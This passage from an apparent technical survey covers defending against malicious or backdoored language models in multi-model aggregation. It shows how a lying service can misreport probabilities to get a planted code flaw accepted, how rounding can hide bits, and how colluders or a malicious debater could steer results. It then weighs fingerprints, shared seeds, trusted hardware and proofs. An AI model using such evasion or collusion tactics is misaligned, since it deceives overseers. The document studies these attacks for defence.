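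For VERDICT, most of the 3.80 probably comes from writing three candidates for every step, because each judge's score takes 1 to 5 tokens while a reasoning step takes 50 to 200. Running the candidates and scores in parallel would reduce the elapsed time but not the computation. Sinha and colleagues also suggest verifying only uncertain steps, but leave this to future work and give no figure for the saving.

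Reasoning Consensus used 4.1 times as many tokens as the majority vote. Since both methods start from the same traces, roughly three quarters of its tokens were used to extract, merge and check steps. The two forms of debate used 31,600 and 33,600 tokens. The majority vote already includes 12 traces. Compared with a single trace, which is closer to the baseline for VERDICT's ratio of 3.80, Reasoning Consensus would use about 49 times as many tokens. Token counts also understate the computation, because the model that extracts the steps has 27 billion parameters, several times as many as most of the models that wrote the traces, and takes more computation per token.

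The VeriHarness figure works out to about $3.85 per attempt, or $38 for the ten attempts on each task. Every method in that comparison received the same ten attempts, so for a user who would otherwise have made only one, the other nine are part of the overhead. Dollar costs also depend on the provider's prices, which can change even if the amount of computation doesn't.

Ranking the methods would require running them on the same questions with the same models and hardware, and measuring both elapsed time and total computation, which nobody seems to have done. Their outputs also differ. VERDICT changes the answer as the model writes it, while Reasoning Consensus gives the reader a map of finished arguments.

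### Whether the trace shows what determined the answer

Auditing assumes that a trace at least partly reflects how the model reached its answer. In the chess experiment, Kim and colleagues checked whether each trace concluded with the move it had rated highest. Qwen3-8B's traces did so in 96% of positions before training with rewards, and in 72% after training that rewarded only the chosen move. In the other 28%, the trace rated a different move highest, so something other than those ratings must have determined the choice. The largest fall in consistency among the models tested was 69%.

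An auditor who saw only one segment at a time would miss this, because each evaluation could be accurate on its own. The audit also has to check that the conclusion follows from the steps.

Rewarding correct intermediate claims raised Qwen3-8B's consistency to 98%. This makes the traces more useful to a reader, but it does not prove that the written analysis produced the move. A model that chose its move first and then wrote evaluations to match would earn the same reward. Huang and colleagues cite Turpin and colleagues (2023), who showed that models can write plausible steps that do not reflect how they reached their answers. TRUST is meant to check for this, but its auditors see only the text. The labels in its main experiment record whether steps and answers are correct, so the 72.4% accuracy does not measure how faithful the traces are.

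A more direct test is to change a step and let the model continue. If someone replaced 0.96 with 0.90 in the tunnel problem, the remaining steps would give about 172 days. A model that still answered 180 without correcting the edit evidently did not rely on that figure. The test requires a service that lets users edit a trace and have the model continue from the edited version. It also works less well against a malicious model, which could recognise the edit and respond as an honest model would.

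A malicious model also controls what its trace says. The model that plants "<=" in place of "<" can write in its trace that the function checks whether the index is below the length of the table. Every step of that reasoning is sound, so an auditor would have to compare it with the program to find the flaw. A provider could also replace the real trace with a tidier one, and proving that a given model produced a text is a separate problem. If an audit finds a bad step, the aggregator therefore has a good reason to reject the answer or abstain, but a clean audit is much weaker evidence that the answer is safe.

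## Checking that models report their samples and probabilities truthfully

The risk bound for consensus sampling assumes that the texts a model writes and the probabilities it reports come from the same distribution. Kalai and colleagues assume that the aggregator can sample from each model's distribution and compute the probability that same distribution assigns to any text. When a model runs on someone else's server, the user has to trust the operator to provide truthful samples and probabilities.

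### How a false report breaks the bound

In the example with three programs, model 3 always writes C, the flawed program. Suppose it reports a probability of 0.01 for C instead of 1. All three reported probabilities for C are then 0.01, so the average of the two lowest equals the average of all three. The acceptance ratio is therefore 1, so the aggregator accepts C whenever a model proposes it. The models still propose C with probability (0.01 + 0.01 + 1) / 3 = 0.34, so one round returns C with that probability, above the bound of 0.01.

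The same calculation works for any text y. Let p(y) be the probability with which a model really writes y, and r(y) the probability it reports. A round returns y with probability

average of all p(y) × average of the s lowest r(y) / average of all r(y)

The proof needs the first average to cancel the last, but if a model lies, the two can differ.

If model 3 also reports zero for A and B, the user receives C 43% of the time over four rounds. That is worse than picking a model at random (34%) and exceeds the 4% bound.

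Long texts make the attack stronger. A real distribution can't give a high probability to many different programs, because its probabilities add up to 1. A lying service can report a probability close to 1 for every honest program, and the aggregator receives too few candidates to detect this. The safe models give any long honest program a tiny probability, so the false report reduces its acceptance ratio to almost zero. If the service also matches the honest scores for its own program, the aggregator returns that program whenever it is proposed. With four rounds, this happens in about 80% of requests. The abstention theorem fails too, since the service can block every honest answer.

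Slightly misreported probabilities do little harm. If every reported probability is within a factor of 1.2 of the true one, the bound grows by a factor of at most 1.2² = 1.44. Voting on finished answers avoids this problem because it doesn't use reported probabilities.

### Malicious weights and malicious services

Consensus sampling therefore tolerates a narrower range of faults than Byzantine ones. The *a* unsafe models may have any output distributions, but they must run on a trusted system. If model 3 is a file of malicious weights on the user's own computer, the scoring pass returns C's true probability of 1, and the aggregator nearly always rejects C. If model 3 is a remote service, its operator can generate C and report a made-up probability for it.

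The direct remedy is for the aggregator to hold the weights, draw the samples and compute the scores itself. It must use the same settings for sampling and scoring, because otherwise even an honest operator can accidentally break the assumption that the scores match the probabilities used for sampling. For example, if it samples from model 2 with the randomness turned off, model 2 always outputs B, but scoring at the normal settings still gives B a probability of 0.59.

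Anyone with enough hardware can apply this remedy to open-weight models, whose weights are public. A company that hosts several models can apply it for its customers, who then have to trust the company. A user who wants to combine closed models from competing developers can't, because the developers won't share the weights. This is unfortunate, because models from separate developers are the least likely to share a backdoor.

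Renting an open-weight model from a hosting company is an intermediate case. Hosts sometimes run something other than what they advertise. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a test by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave outputs that did not match those of the published weights. If a host uses a cheaper version for both writing and scoring, the bound still holds, but the user may have lost one of the safe models.

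Signing the reported numbers doesn't help. In tests by Brito and Baquero (2026), in *When Latent Agents Lie*, message authentication caught all 295 messages that someone had altered in transit, but it can't detect a sender that signs false content. A useful check has to cover two things, the score and the way the service drew the text:

| Method | Checks the score | Checks how the text was drawn | Checker needs the weights |
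|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the scoring pass | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fingerprints of internal activations | Yes | No | Yes |
| Repeating the request with a shared random seed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trusted hardware | Yes, if the approved software computes it | Yes, if the same software draws the text | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes, if the proof covers it | Only if the proof includes the random draw | No |

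### Re-running a share of the requests

Someone who holds the weights can repeat a scoring pass and compare the result with the service's report. Rounding varies from run to run, so the two will rarely match exactly and the checker has to allow a margin of error. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that gave Qwen3-235B the same prompt 1,000 times with random sampling turned off and got 80 different texts.

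Checking every request would be expensive, so an auditor can re-run some at random. The auditor pays for the re-runs, and the service bears no extra cost. Suppose the auditor re-runs 5% of requests and a re-run always detects cheating. A service that sends 60 dishonest replies then escapes detection with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or about 0.046. If a re-run detects cheating only half the time, that probability rises to 0.975⁶⁰, or about 0.22.

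Audits like this deter operators who cheat repeatedly to save money. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model whose training relied on computers that the organisers did not control. Validators could check a random share of the work, reward valid batches and penalise invalid ones. Since the operators didn't know which batches would be checked, they had a reason to do all of them honestly. But an attacker can plant a vulnerability with one dishonest reply, and an audit of 5% of replies misses it 95% of the time.

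Consensus sampling allows a stricter check, in which the aggregator verifies only the candidate it is about to return and all the scores for it, and rejects the candidate if the check fails. A text then reaches the user only if the model drew it and every score is correct, so the original bound applies. A service that misreports can still force rejections, but each failed check identifies it. Repeating a scoring pass is not enough, because it verifies the scores but not that the model drew the text.

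A user without the weights can only compare a service's behaviour with a known reference. *One Token Is Enough* identifies models from the distribution of their one-word answers to everyday questions. This can reveal a substituted model, but a malicious service that has the real model can use that model for every reply except the one it wants to corrupt.

### Activation fingerprints

A provider can also supply evidence from the model's internal activations. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider records the 128 largest activations in the model's last hidden layer once every 32 tokens and compresses them into 258 bytes. The checker runs the model over the prompt and the finished text in one pass, then compares the resulting activations with the record.

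The method uses the largest activations because rounding affects them least. When Ong and colleagues varied the graphics processors and the software for one part of the model, at most 28 of the 128 values differed in their exponent, a rough measure of size, which was below the rejection cutoff of 38. When they secretly added instructions to the prompt, at least 67 values differed. They found no errors in their tests, but warned that the margin is small between 16-bit and 8-bit versions of the same model.

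For a model with 13 billion parameters, recording took the provider 0.26 milliseconds per token and a check took 81 milliseconds. Newer methods are more sensitive or take less computation. Activation-DiFR, proposed by Karvonen and colleagues, compresses the activations with a random projection and needs two tokens to recognise a model with weights reduced to 4 bits. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports that the provider spends an extra 0.97% of the time needed to generate 512 tokens, and the checker spends 0.12%.

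These overheads are low enough for everyday use, but the fingerprints don't stop the attack on C, because they show only that the model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it. A service can write C by any method it likes, run an honest model over the finished text, and submit that model's true probability of 0.01 with a perfect fingerprint. Both Ong and Karvonen and their colleagues acknowledge this.

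### A shared random seed

The aggregator can check the draw itself by choosing the seed, which is the starting value for the random-number generator used to sample from the language model. The same seed always produces the same random numbers, so there is nearly always only one correct text for the service to return.

Token-DiFR, the other method of Karvonen and colleagues, works with a common sampling procedure that adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. In the opening case, an honest model gave "<" a probability of 0.8 and "<=" a probability of 0.02. Their scores are the logarithms of these probabilities, −0.22 and −3.91. Suppose the seed produces the random numbers 0.5 for "<" and 0.9 for "<=". The totals are then 0.28 and −3.01, so the model should write "<". If the service returned "<=", the checker finds a gap of 3.29, far more than rounding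 would normally cause.

In tests on three models, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly between provider and checker. The method needed about 300 tokens to detect 4-bit weights reliably, and between 1,000 and 5,000 for subtler changes. Differences between processors made it less sensitive. With Qwen3-30B-A3B running on two types of processor, it could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0. The provider does no extra work, and the checker needs one pass over each text, which often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generation.

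The standard version averages the gaps over many tokens. This works for finding a badly configured server, but one planted token would barely move the average over a long program. An aggregator meant to catch planted flaws should also check the largest gap.

A malicious service can still exploit rounding to hide information. If 2% of tokens can legitimately differ, a 500-token text has about ten places where the service can choose between two tokens without arousing suspicion. These choices can hide roughly 10 bits, whereas the theorem for consensus sampling with R = 4 allows 2.3 bits.

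The checker must also reproduce the provider's sampling software exactly. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) gives an example from Ollama, software for running models locally. Ollama doesn't draw a random number when its filters leave only one possible token. If the checker draws one anyway, its random numbers won't match Ollama's for the rest of the text. The provider also must not choose the seed, because it could try thousands of seeds until one produced the output it wanted.

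### Trusted hardware

The methods so far require the checker to have the model's weights, which rules out most closed models. Some processors offer an alternative called a trusted execution environment. The processor encrypts a program's memory so that the machine's operator can neither read nor change it. It also signs a measurement of the software loaded at the start. A remote user can check this signature against the manufacturer's keys, a process called attestation.

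If the measured software includes the weights, the sampler and the scoring code, attestation covers every assumption of consensus sampling. Rounding differences don't matter, because nobody has to repeat the calculation.

Running a model under confidential computing need not slow it much. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4% to 8% loss of throughput on Nvidia's H100 processors, and *EnclaveX* (2026) found that the loss on the newer H200 shrinks as inputs and batches grow. For the B200, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, report a loss of 1% to 3% with a well-configured system and 30% to 40% with standard software. They work for Confidential.ai, but their figures are fairly credible because they compared the same machine with the protection on and off. They did not measure how long attestation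 takes, which is the part of the overhead that falls on the checker.

They also did not test whether the protection holds, which is the main doubt about the method. The user has to trust the manufacturer and assume that the operator can't break into the hardware, even though a malicious operator has physical access to it. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), attackers extracted a key on which Intel's attestation depends by probing a server's memory connections. An operator with such a key could presumably sign a false measurement. Trusted hardware is a good defence against a host that cuts corners, but it protects less well against a determined attacker who owns the machine.

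### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. For each request, it produces a proof that these weights give the claimed result. Anyone can check the proof, and it reveals nothing else about the weights.

*Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) points out that a proof over secret weights shows only that some weights give this output. The provider must therefore commit to its weights before it sees the prompt and use the same weights to generate and score text. Otherwise it could prove the text with one set of weights and the score with another. Consensus sampling can cope with malicious weights, but only if they are fixed in this way.

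Proofs used to be far too slow, and the best-known early figures are confusing. Karvonen and colleagues state that zkLLM (2024) needed 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model. Ong and colleagues list the same 803 seconds as the time to check the proof. Both multiply this by 2,000 tokens and get 18 days. But *Sable* (2026) puts zkLLM's proving time at 30.2 trillionths of a second per parameter per token, and at that rate 803 seconds covers about 2,000 tokens. Proving the score of a finished text of that length would therefore take about 13 minutes.

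Recent systems are much faster:

| System | Model | Proving time per parameter and token, in trillionths of a second | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2-13B | 30.2 | Yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | A large mixture of experts | 0.56 (active parameters only) | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.48–0.75 | No |

The comparison comes from *Sable* and somewhat favors the newer systems because they ran on faster processors. At Sable's rate, proving the score of a 500-token text under a model with 32 billion parameters would take roughly 8 to 12 seconds, still many times longer than computing the score. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that FlashProve's proving time per processor is 71 to 93 times that of an ordinary pass over the same text. Without graphics processors, proving is slow even for tiny models. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), a proof for GPT-2 Small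 with 16 tokens of context took 104 seconds.

Checking a proof is much faster than generating one. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately, so many machines can share the work, and checking the proofs for 12 layers takes about 22 milliseconds.

Most proofs cover a version of the model that uses whole numbers or fixed-point arithmetic, while commercial servers use floating-point arithmetic. The two round differently, and Song points out that they can diverge on long texts, in which case an honest provider can't prove its own answer. The provider could serve the version the proof covers instead, but would lose the speed of its normal software.

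Two proposals reduce the computation needed by checking only part of the calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the provider commits to every activation, and the checker then follows a random path from the output back to the input, verifying each step. This cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds. But the formal guarantee applies only when the provider uses a model that behaves very differently from the right one, and opening the path reveals some of the model's internal values. The paper also describes a version with two servers, at least one of them honest. If the servers disagree, the checker narrows the dispute to a single step and verifies only that step.

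Song's own system works with unmodified commercial software and hides the weights. It allows for rounding at each operation and checks a random sample of operations and tokens. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Song designed the system to catch providers that secretly use a cheaper model, and the tolerance is reasonable for that purpose. But it offers no protection against a service that changes a single token, such as "<" to "<=". Lowering the limit to 10% would require 6.6 times as much proving work and still miss such a change. The system also doesn't yet cover reported probabilities, and the evidence for it comes from one independent researcher's preprint.

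Proofs would be most useful for consensus sampling if they covered the full calculation, the score and a draw made with the aggregator's seed. For now, trusted hardware is the more practical protection for users who can't hold the weights, as long as the machine's owner is not the likely attacker.

### Correct computation and safe models

All of these methods check that a particular model produced a particular text or number, but not whether the model is safe. If models 2 and 3 share a backdoor that makes them write C, the user will still receive C most of the time, even if every report is true.

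Similarly, a proof could show that a provider did not replace a model's reasoning trace with a tidier one, but not that the reasoning is correct. A model is just as likely to miscalculate inside a trusted processor, and a valid proof of its calculation would confirm only that the model produced it.

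## Latency and total computation compared

A method can answer quickly and still use a lot of computation. Latency depends only on the longest chain of steps that must run in sequence, while total computation also includes everything that runs in parallel. If three models each take 20 seconds to write an answer, a user who asks all three at once waits 20 seconds but uses 60 seconds of machine time.

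### A formula for each method

Let g be the time a model takes to generate an answer, and c the time it takes to score, judge or read a finished answer once. N is the average number of rounds that consensus sampling runs, b is the number of leaders that fail before one succeeds, and d is the number of rounds in a debate. The formulas assume that all models are equally fast, that independent steps run at the same time, and that messages take no time.

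| Method | Time to answer | Answers generated | Passes over finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-round vote | g | k | 0 |
| Consensus sampling, one round at a time | N(g + c) | N | kN |
| Consensus sampling, all rounds at once | g + c | R | kR |
| Leader-based exchange | (b + 1)(g + c) | b + 1 | (b + 1)(k − 1) |
| Leaderless exchange | g + c | k | k² |
| Debate | dg + (d − 1)kc | dk | (d − 1)k² |

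Total machine time is g times the number of answers generated plus c times the number of passes.

In the leader-based row, only the leader writes an answer, and the other models read it and give a one-word verdict. Luo and colleagues have every model write its own answer for comparison, which raises the number of answers per round from one to k. In the leaderless row, every model writes an answer and then scores all k answers.

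In a debate, each model reads all the answers from the previous round before it writes a new one. If it also rereads every earlier round, the number of passes grows with the square of the number of rounds. Three models debating for five rounds would then need 90 passes instead of 36.

### How many rounds consensus sampling needs

Consensus sampling always runs its first round. It runs the second only if the first fails, which has probability 1 − Z, and the third only if the first two fail, which has probability (1 − Z)². The average number of rounds is therefore

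N = 1 + (1 − Z) + (1 − Z)² + … + (1 − Z)ᴿ⁻¹ = (1 − (1 − Z)ᴿ) / Z

In the example with programs A, B and C, Z is 0.455 and R is 4, so consensus sampling generates an average of N = (1 − 0.088) / 0.455 ≈ 2.0 programs per request, while a vote among three models generates three. But Kalai and colleagues count k probability evaluations for every candidate, and k is 3 here, so consensus sampling also needs about six scoring passes.

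Consensus sampling takes less machine time than the vote only if hardware scores existing text much faster than it generates new text. A model processes every token of a text whether it writes the text or scores it, and consensus sampling processes more tokens in total. With answers of 2,000 tokens, it processes about 16,000 tokens and the vote 6,000. In this example, scoring has to be at least six times as fast as generation for consensus sampling to save machine time. Karvonen and colleagues put the ratio at three to five for their checks, in which case the vote would take less machine time. The model that wrote a candidate has already computed its own probabilities, so software that keeps them saves one scoring pass in three and lowers the required ratio to about four.

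Any advantage disappears when Z is small. The table shows how many rounds a user must allow to keep abstention below 10%, if each generation takes 20 seconds and each scoring pass takes one:

| Z | R needed | Average number of rounds | Average time, one round at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.455 | 4 | 2.0 | 42 seconds |
| 0.1 | 22 | 9.0 | 3 minutes |
| 0.05 | 45 | 18 | 6 minutes |
| 0.01 | 230 | 90 | 32 minutes |

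Once Z falls below about 0.3, consensus sampling generates more answers than the three-model vote. Z may be much lower for long answers. If every token has a Bhattacharyya coefficient of 0.99, as in the earlier length calculation, Z for a 2,000-token answer is at most about one in a billion, and the aggregator would need close to a billion rounds on average. Adding hardware would not make that practical, so consensus sampling needs more overlap between the models to handle long answers.

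### Drawing all the candidates at once

The rounds of consensus sampling are independent, because a rejected candidate has no effect on the next one. The aggregator can therefore draw all R candidates at once, have the models score them, and return the first one accepted. This gives exactly the same distribution of results as running the rounds in sequence.

Drawing the candidates for all four rounds at once cuts the average time for the three programs from 42 seconds to 21. The aggregator always generates four candidates instead of an average of 2.0, so machine time doubles from 46 seconds to 92. For small Z and 10% abstention, drawing everything at once takes about 2.6 times as much computation as running the rounds in sequence.

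Drawing candidates in batches is a good compromise between latency and total computation. If the aggregator draws two candidates and draws two more only if it rejects both, it needs the second batch 30% of the time. The average latency is then 27 seconds, and the average machine time is 60 seconds, the same as for a three-model vote.

The first accepted candidate should be determined by an order fixed in advance, not by arrival time. Otherwise a malicious model could get its candidates tested before the others by answering quickly. The bound of R times the safe models' average risk would still hold, because it allows for every candidate that passes. But the risk in the example could rise from 0.020 to 0.039, just under the bound of 0.04.

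### Waiting for the slowest model

Real models differ greatly in speed, and a vote that waits for everyone takes as long as its slowest member. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, timed GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 as they answered the same questions:

| Benchmark | Fastest model | Middle model | Slowest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.3 s | 4.4 s | 15.2 s |
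| MMLU | 2.5 s | 5.8 s | 45.0 s |
| AIME | 5.8 s | 29.4 s | 370.6 s |

Dropping one model would not solve this, because the slowest model varied from round to round. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 was slowest in 50% of rounds, GPT-5-mini in 42% and Gemini in 8%.

A quorum of two out of three avoids most of the delay, because the aggregator can return an answer as soon as two models agree. When the two fastest models agree, the wait on AIME drops from about six minutes to 30 seconds. Quorums also make long delays rarer. If each model is independently slow on 5% of requests, a vote that waits for all three is slow 14% of the time, but at least two of the three are slow together only 0.7% of the time.

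This does not weaken the vote as long as the aggregator waits for a + 1 matching answers. Taking the most common answer among the first few replies would be a mistake, because colluders can make sure they reply first.

Consensus sampling is more exposed to delay because every model has to score every candidate. If a model doesn't respond in time, the aggregator can count its scores as zero for the rest of the request and discard any candidates it wrote. The model then has the same effect as one that gives every sound answer zero probability, so the risk bound still holds. If model 3 in the example stopped responding, Z would fall only from 0.455 to 0.45.

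Stopping early can also save computation. In *EMS* (2026), the aggregator consults models in order of expected reliability and stops once the leading answer is stable. Stopping early reduced the average from 7,381 tokens to 5,121, and a better order reduced it to 4,123. Many of the errors after an early stop seem to have been on questions the full panel would also have got wrong. However, asking models one after another makes the chain longer, so this method saves tokens but takes more time.

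A simple stopping rule can reduce accuracy. *LAMaS* (2026) reports a test in which an existing multi-agent system stopped launching models once two had agreed. On GSM8K, this cut the time per question from 32.3 to 26.9 seconds and the cost from 0.18 to 0.14 cents, but accuracy fell from 93.3% to 92.6%. LAMaS itself, which learns how to arrange the models' work for low latency, took 20.6 seconds at almost the original accuracy.

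### Aegean: waiting until agreement is stable

Models that read each other's work can change their answers, so a majority may not last. In an example from Ruan and colleagues, three models answer a mathematics problem with 17, 17 and 13. After they exchange their reasoning, the first model corrects its mistake and the answers become 13, 17 and 13. An aggregator that stopped at the first majority would have returned 17, which is wrong. Classical protocols avoid this problem because a value stays fixed once a quorum has accepted it.

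Ruan and colleagues designed a protocol called Aegean to detect when agreement has settled:

1. A leader sends the question to all the models and waits for answers from a majority.
2. It sends those answers, with their reasoning, back to all the models, and each writes a revised answer.
3. It again waits only for a majority, then checks whether at least α of the revised answers match.
4. If the same answer has had α supporters for β rounds in a row, the leader returns it and cancels any generation still running. Otherwise it starts another round.

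The default settings are three models, α = 2, β = 2 and at most five rounds. If two models give the answer 13 in both the first and second rounds of revision, the protocol stops after the second. If the majority answer changes from 17 to 13 in the second round, the count restarts and the protocol needs a third round.

A second round of agreement raised accuracy on GSM8K from 85% (β = 1) to about 98% (β = 2). Raising β to 4 brought no further gain and took twice as long as β = 1.

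Aegean tolerates crash faults in a minority of the models but has no stated guarantee against Byzantine faults. A malicious leader could return any answer. A malicious member could repeat 17 in every round and argue for it, and Aegean would return 17 if one honest model agreed twice in a row.

The proof also assumes that a model which reads several solutions always writes one at least as good as the best of them. Ruan and colleagues tested this by letting a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, exchange answers with DeepSeek-R1. On AIME, Llama's accuracy rose from 3% to 54%, while DeepSeek-R1's stayed near 70%. Under the assumption, Llama should have reached at least 70% too, because it had read DeepSeek-R1's answers. The results support the idea that models usually learn from better reasoning, but not the guarantee that answers never get worse.

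The main tests compared Aegean with a conventional system that waits for every model in every round and takes a majority vote at the end. With GPT-5-mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash running on commercial services, the average times were:

| Benchmark | Aegean | Conventional system | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8.0 s | 49.2 s | 6.2 |
| MMLU | 13.8 s | 57.2 s | 4.1 |
| AIME | 26.4 s | 72.5 s | 2.7 |
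| IMO problems | 198.8 s | 543.6 s | 2.7 |

Ruan and colleagues report that Aegean is 1.2 to 20 times faster than conventional systems. The factor of 20 comes from a test on AIME, run on their own machines at one request per second. Aegean took 325 seconds, while a conventional system with up to six rounds took 6,571. Requests spent much of that longer time in a queue because the conventional system could not keep up with new ones. When the conventional system was limited to four rounds, Aegean was 2.9 times faster.

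Token savings were smaller on hard questions. Aegean cut the tokens generated per question from 5,700 to 1,300 on GSM8K, but only from 73,800 to 64,800 on the IMO problems, where the models took longer to agree. Its accuracy was at most 2.5 percentage points below that of the conventional system. On the IMO problems, it scored 47%, compared with 49.5% for the conventional system and 18% for the best single model.

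These results are strong evidence against waiting for every model and running a fixed number of rounds. They are less informative about whether several rounds are worthwhile, because the main comparison did not include a one-round vote.

### When extra rounds are not worth the wait

Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, did include one. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered up to 200 questions from each of two benchmarks under three protocols:

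| Benchmark | Protocol | Calls per question | Time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | One-round vote | 3 | 10.0 s | 99.0% |
| GSM8K | Five rounds of debate | 15 | 42.2 s | 99.0% |
| GSM8K | Adaptive stopping | 4.1 | 12.1 s | 97.0% |
| MMLU | One-round vote | 3 | 12.0 s | 94.4% |
| MMLU | Five rounds of debate | 15 | 52.5 s | 93.8% |
| MMLU | Adaptive stopping | 32 | 116.1 s | 94.2% |

Five rounds took a little over four times as long as one, close to what the formula predicts. None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. The models already scored near the maximum on both benchmarks, so debate could improve accuracy only slightly. It may still be worthwhile on harder questions or with weaker models.

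The adaptive protocol uses a statistical test that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. After each round, a judge model scores how closely the answers agree, from 0 to 1. The software calculates the ratio of how likely that score would be if the models were converging on a right answer to how likely it would be if they were not. It adds up the logarithms of these ratios and stops when the total rises above 2.94 or falls below −2.94, or after eight rounds.

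On GSM8K, the judge's scores averaged 0.85 when the group was right and 0.38 when it was wrong, so one round was nearly always enough. On MMLU, the averages were 0.93 and 0.95, so agreement did not indicate whether the group was right, and the debate ran to the eight-round limit on 99.5% of questions. The user would have waited almost ten times as long as for a simple vote. Morandi recommends testing the judge on a small set of questions first, which would have revealed the problem. He did not test the method against malicious models and notes that such a model could end a debate early by creating false agreement.

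Using fewer resources per round can also increase the number of rounds. In *A Control-Theoretic Approach for Resource-Aware Consensus in Multi-Agent AI* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash agents reached agreement in 9 rounds when they all communicated with each other in every round, and in 15 rounds with an adaptive strategy that could use a less resource-intensive mode of exchange.

### The cost of failed leaders

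If a leader's proposal fails, the next leader has to start again, so b failures in a row add b rounds of generation and checking. If writing an answer takes 20 seconds and checking it takes one second, a group takes 21 seconds when its first leader succeeds, 42 seconds with one failure and 63 with two. Jo and Park found the same nearly linear growth in their simulation of leader-based protocols.

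A silent leader wastes the whole time limit, and the right limit is hard to choose. In measurements by Ruan and colleagues, the slowest model took 371 seconds on AIME, so a five-minute limit would cause some honest leaders to be replaced. A ten-minute limit would let each malicious leader waste ten minutes by staying silent. Leaderless exchange avoids repeated leader failures by having every model write an answer at the start.

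### A calculated comparison

The table applies the formulas to three models that write 2,000-token answers. **All figures are calculated, not measured.** Each generation takes 20 seconds, and each pass over one answer takes one second. A model that reads three answers in one prompt takes three seconds.

| Method | Average time (s) | Answers generated | Passes | Machine time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
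| One model | 20 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| One-round vote | 20 | 3 | 0 | 60 |
| Vote, third model only if two disagree (10% of requests) | 22 | 2.1 | 0 | 42 |
| Consensus sampling, Z = 0.455, R = 4, in sequence | 42 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 46 |
| The same, all at once | 21 | 4 | 12 | 92 |
| Consensus sampling, Z = 0.05, R = 45, in sequence | 378 | 18 | 54 | 414 |
| The same, all at once | 21 | 45 | 135 | 1,035 |
| Leader-based exchange, no failures | 21 | 1 | 2 | 22 |
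| Leader-based exchange, one failure | 42 | 2 | 4 | 44 |
| Leaderless exchange | 21 | 3 | 9 | 69 |
| Debate, two rounds | 43 | 6 | 9 | 129 |
| Debate, five rounds | 112 | 15 | 36 | 336 |

When Z is 0.05, consensus sampling with enough hardware still takes only a second longer than a vote, but it uses 17 times as much machine time. A user who cannot run 45 generations at once would wait longer than 21 seconds.

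Leader-based exchange takes little computation because only one model writes an answer, but the others can reject that answer only for flaws they notice. It would not protect against the planted vulnerability. A vote that brings in a third model only to settle disagreements takes slightly less computation than consensus sampling run in sequence and is nearly twice as fast, but it works only if honest models give matching answers.

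### Why published times do not give a ranking

Several of the timing studies use GSM8K, but their results are not directly comparable because the differences between models and services are larger than many of the differences between methods. Aegean took 8.0 seconds, less than the 10.0 seconds that Morandi measured for a one-round vote, even though Aegean needs at least two rounds of revision. This is probably because Ruan and colleagues used smaller, faster models. In a third setup, the system that stopped after two models agreed took 26.9 seconds.

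Other figures are even harder to compare. Jo and Park ran their workers on consumer graphics cards and used questions from MMLU-Pro. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* gives latency figures for Reliable Consensus Sampling without a unit. Kalai and colleagues' string test took under a minute on a laptop, and their image test took about ten minutes on four GB300 processors. Neither test involved text from a language model, so neither time shows how long a user would wait for an answer. Ranking the methods would require running them all with the same models, questions, hardware and load.

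### Prices of multi-model services

Companies began selling answers combined from several models to ordinary users in 2026. OpenRouter's *Fusion* sends a prompt to a panel of models in parallel, and a judge model compares their responses and writes the final answer. vLLM's *Beyond One Model* (2026) describes the same pattern for people who run their own models, and recommends it for requests where several independent passes are "worth the latency". Under the assumptions of the calculated table, a panel of three and a judge would take 43 seconds to answer, because the judge cannot start writing until the panel has finished, and would use 83 seconds of machine time.

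LeoDex's *OpenRouter Fusion API combines multiple AI models in parallel* reports that Fusion users pay the combined cost of all the underlying responses. A panel of cheap models can still cost less than one expensive model. Data Science Dojo's *OpenRouter Fusion API* reports that a budget panel scored 64.7% on DRACO, a benchmark of research tasks, against 60.0% for GPT-5.5 alone, at about half the cost of the top configuration. AI CERTs, a certification company, reports that Perplexity instead includes its Model Council in a subscription that costs $200 a month or $2,000 a year. The company then bears the cost of the extra computation, and users see no price for individual questions.

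These services are marketed as a way to get better answers, not as protection against a malicious model. Combining Claude Opus 4.8 with itself raised its DRACO score from 58.8% to 65.5%, even though two copies of the same model share any backdoor. The judge alone writes the final answer, so a malicious judge could ignore the whole panel.

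## Shared errors and deliberate collusion

Adding models to a group protects the user only if the models don't all fail together. They may fail together because they have learned the same mistakes, or because some of them are colluding to change the result. The aggregator often can't tell which, since it receives several copies of the same wrong answer in either case.

### How often models make the same mistake

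Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This leaves out the questions that both get right, on which accurate models agree even if their errors are independent. The answers came from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Average agreement when both are wrong | Agreement if wrong answers were random |
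|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
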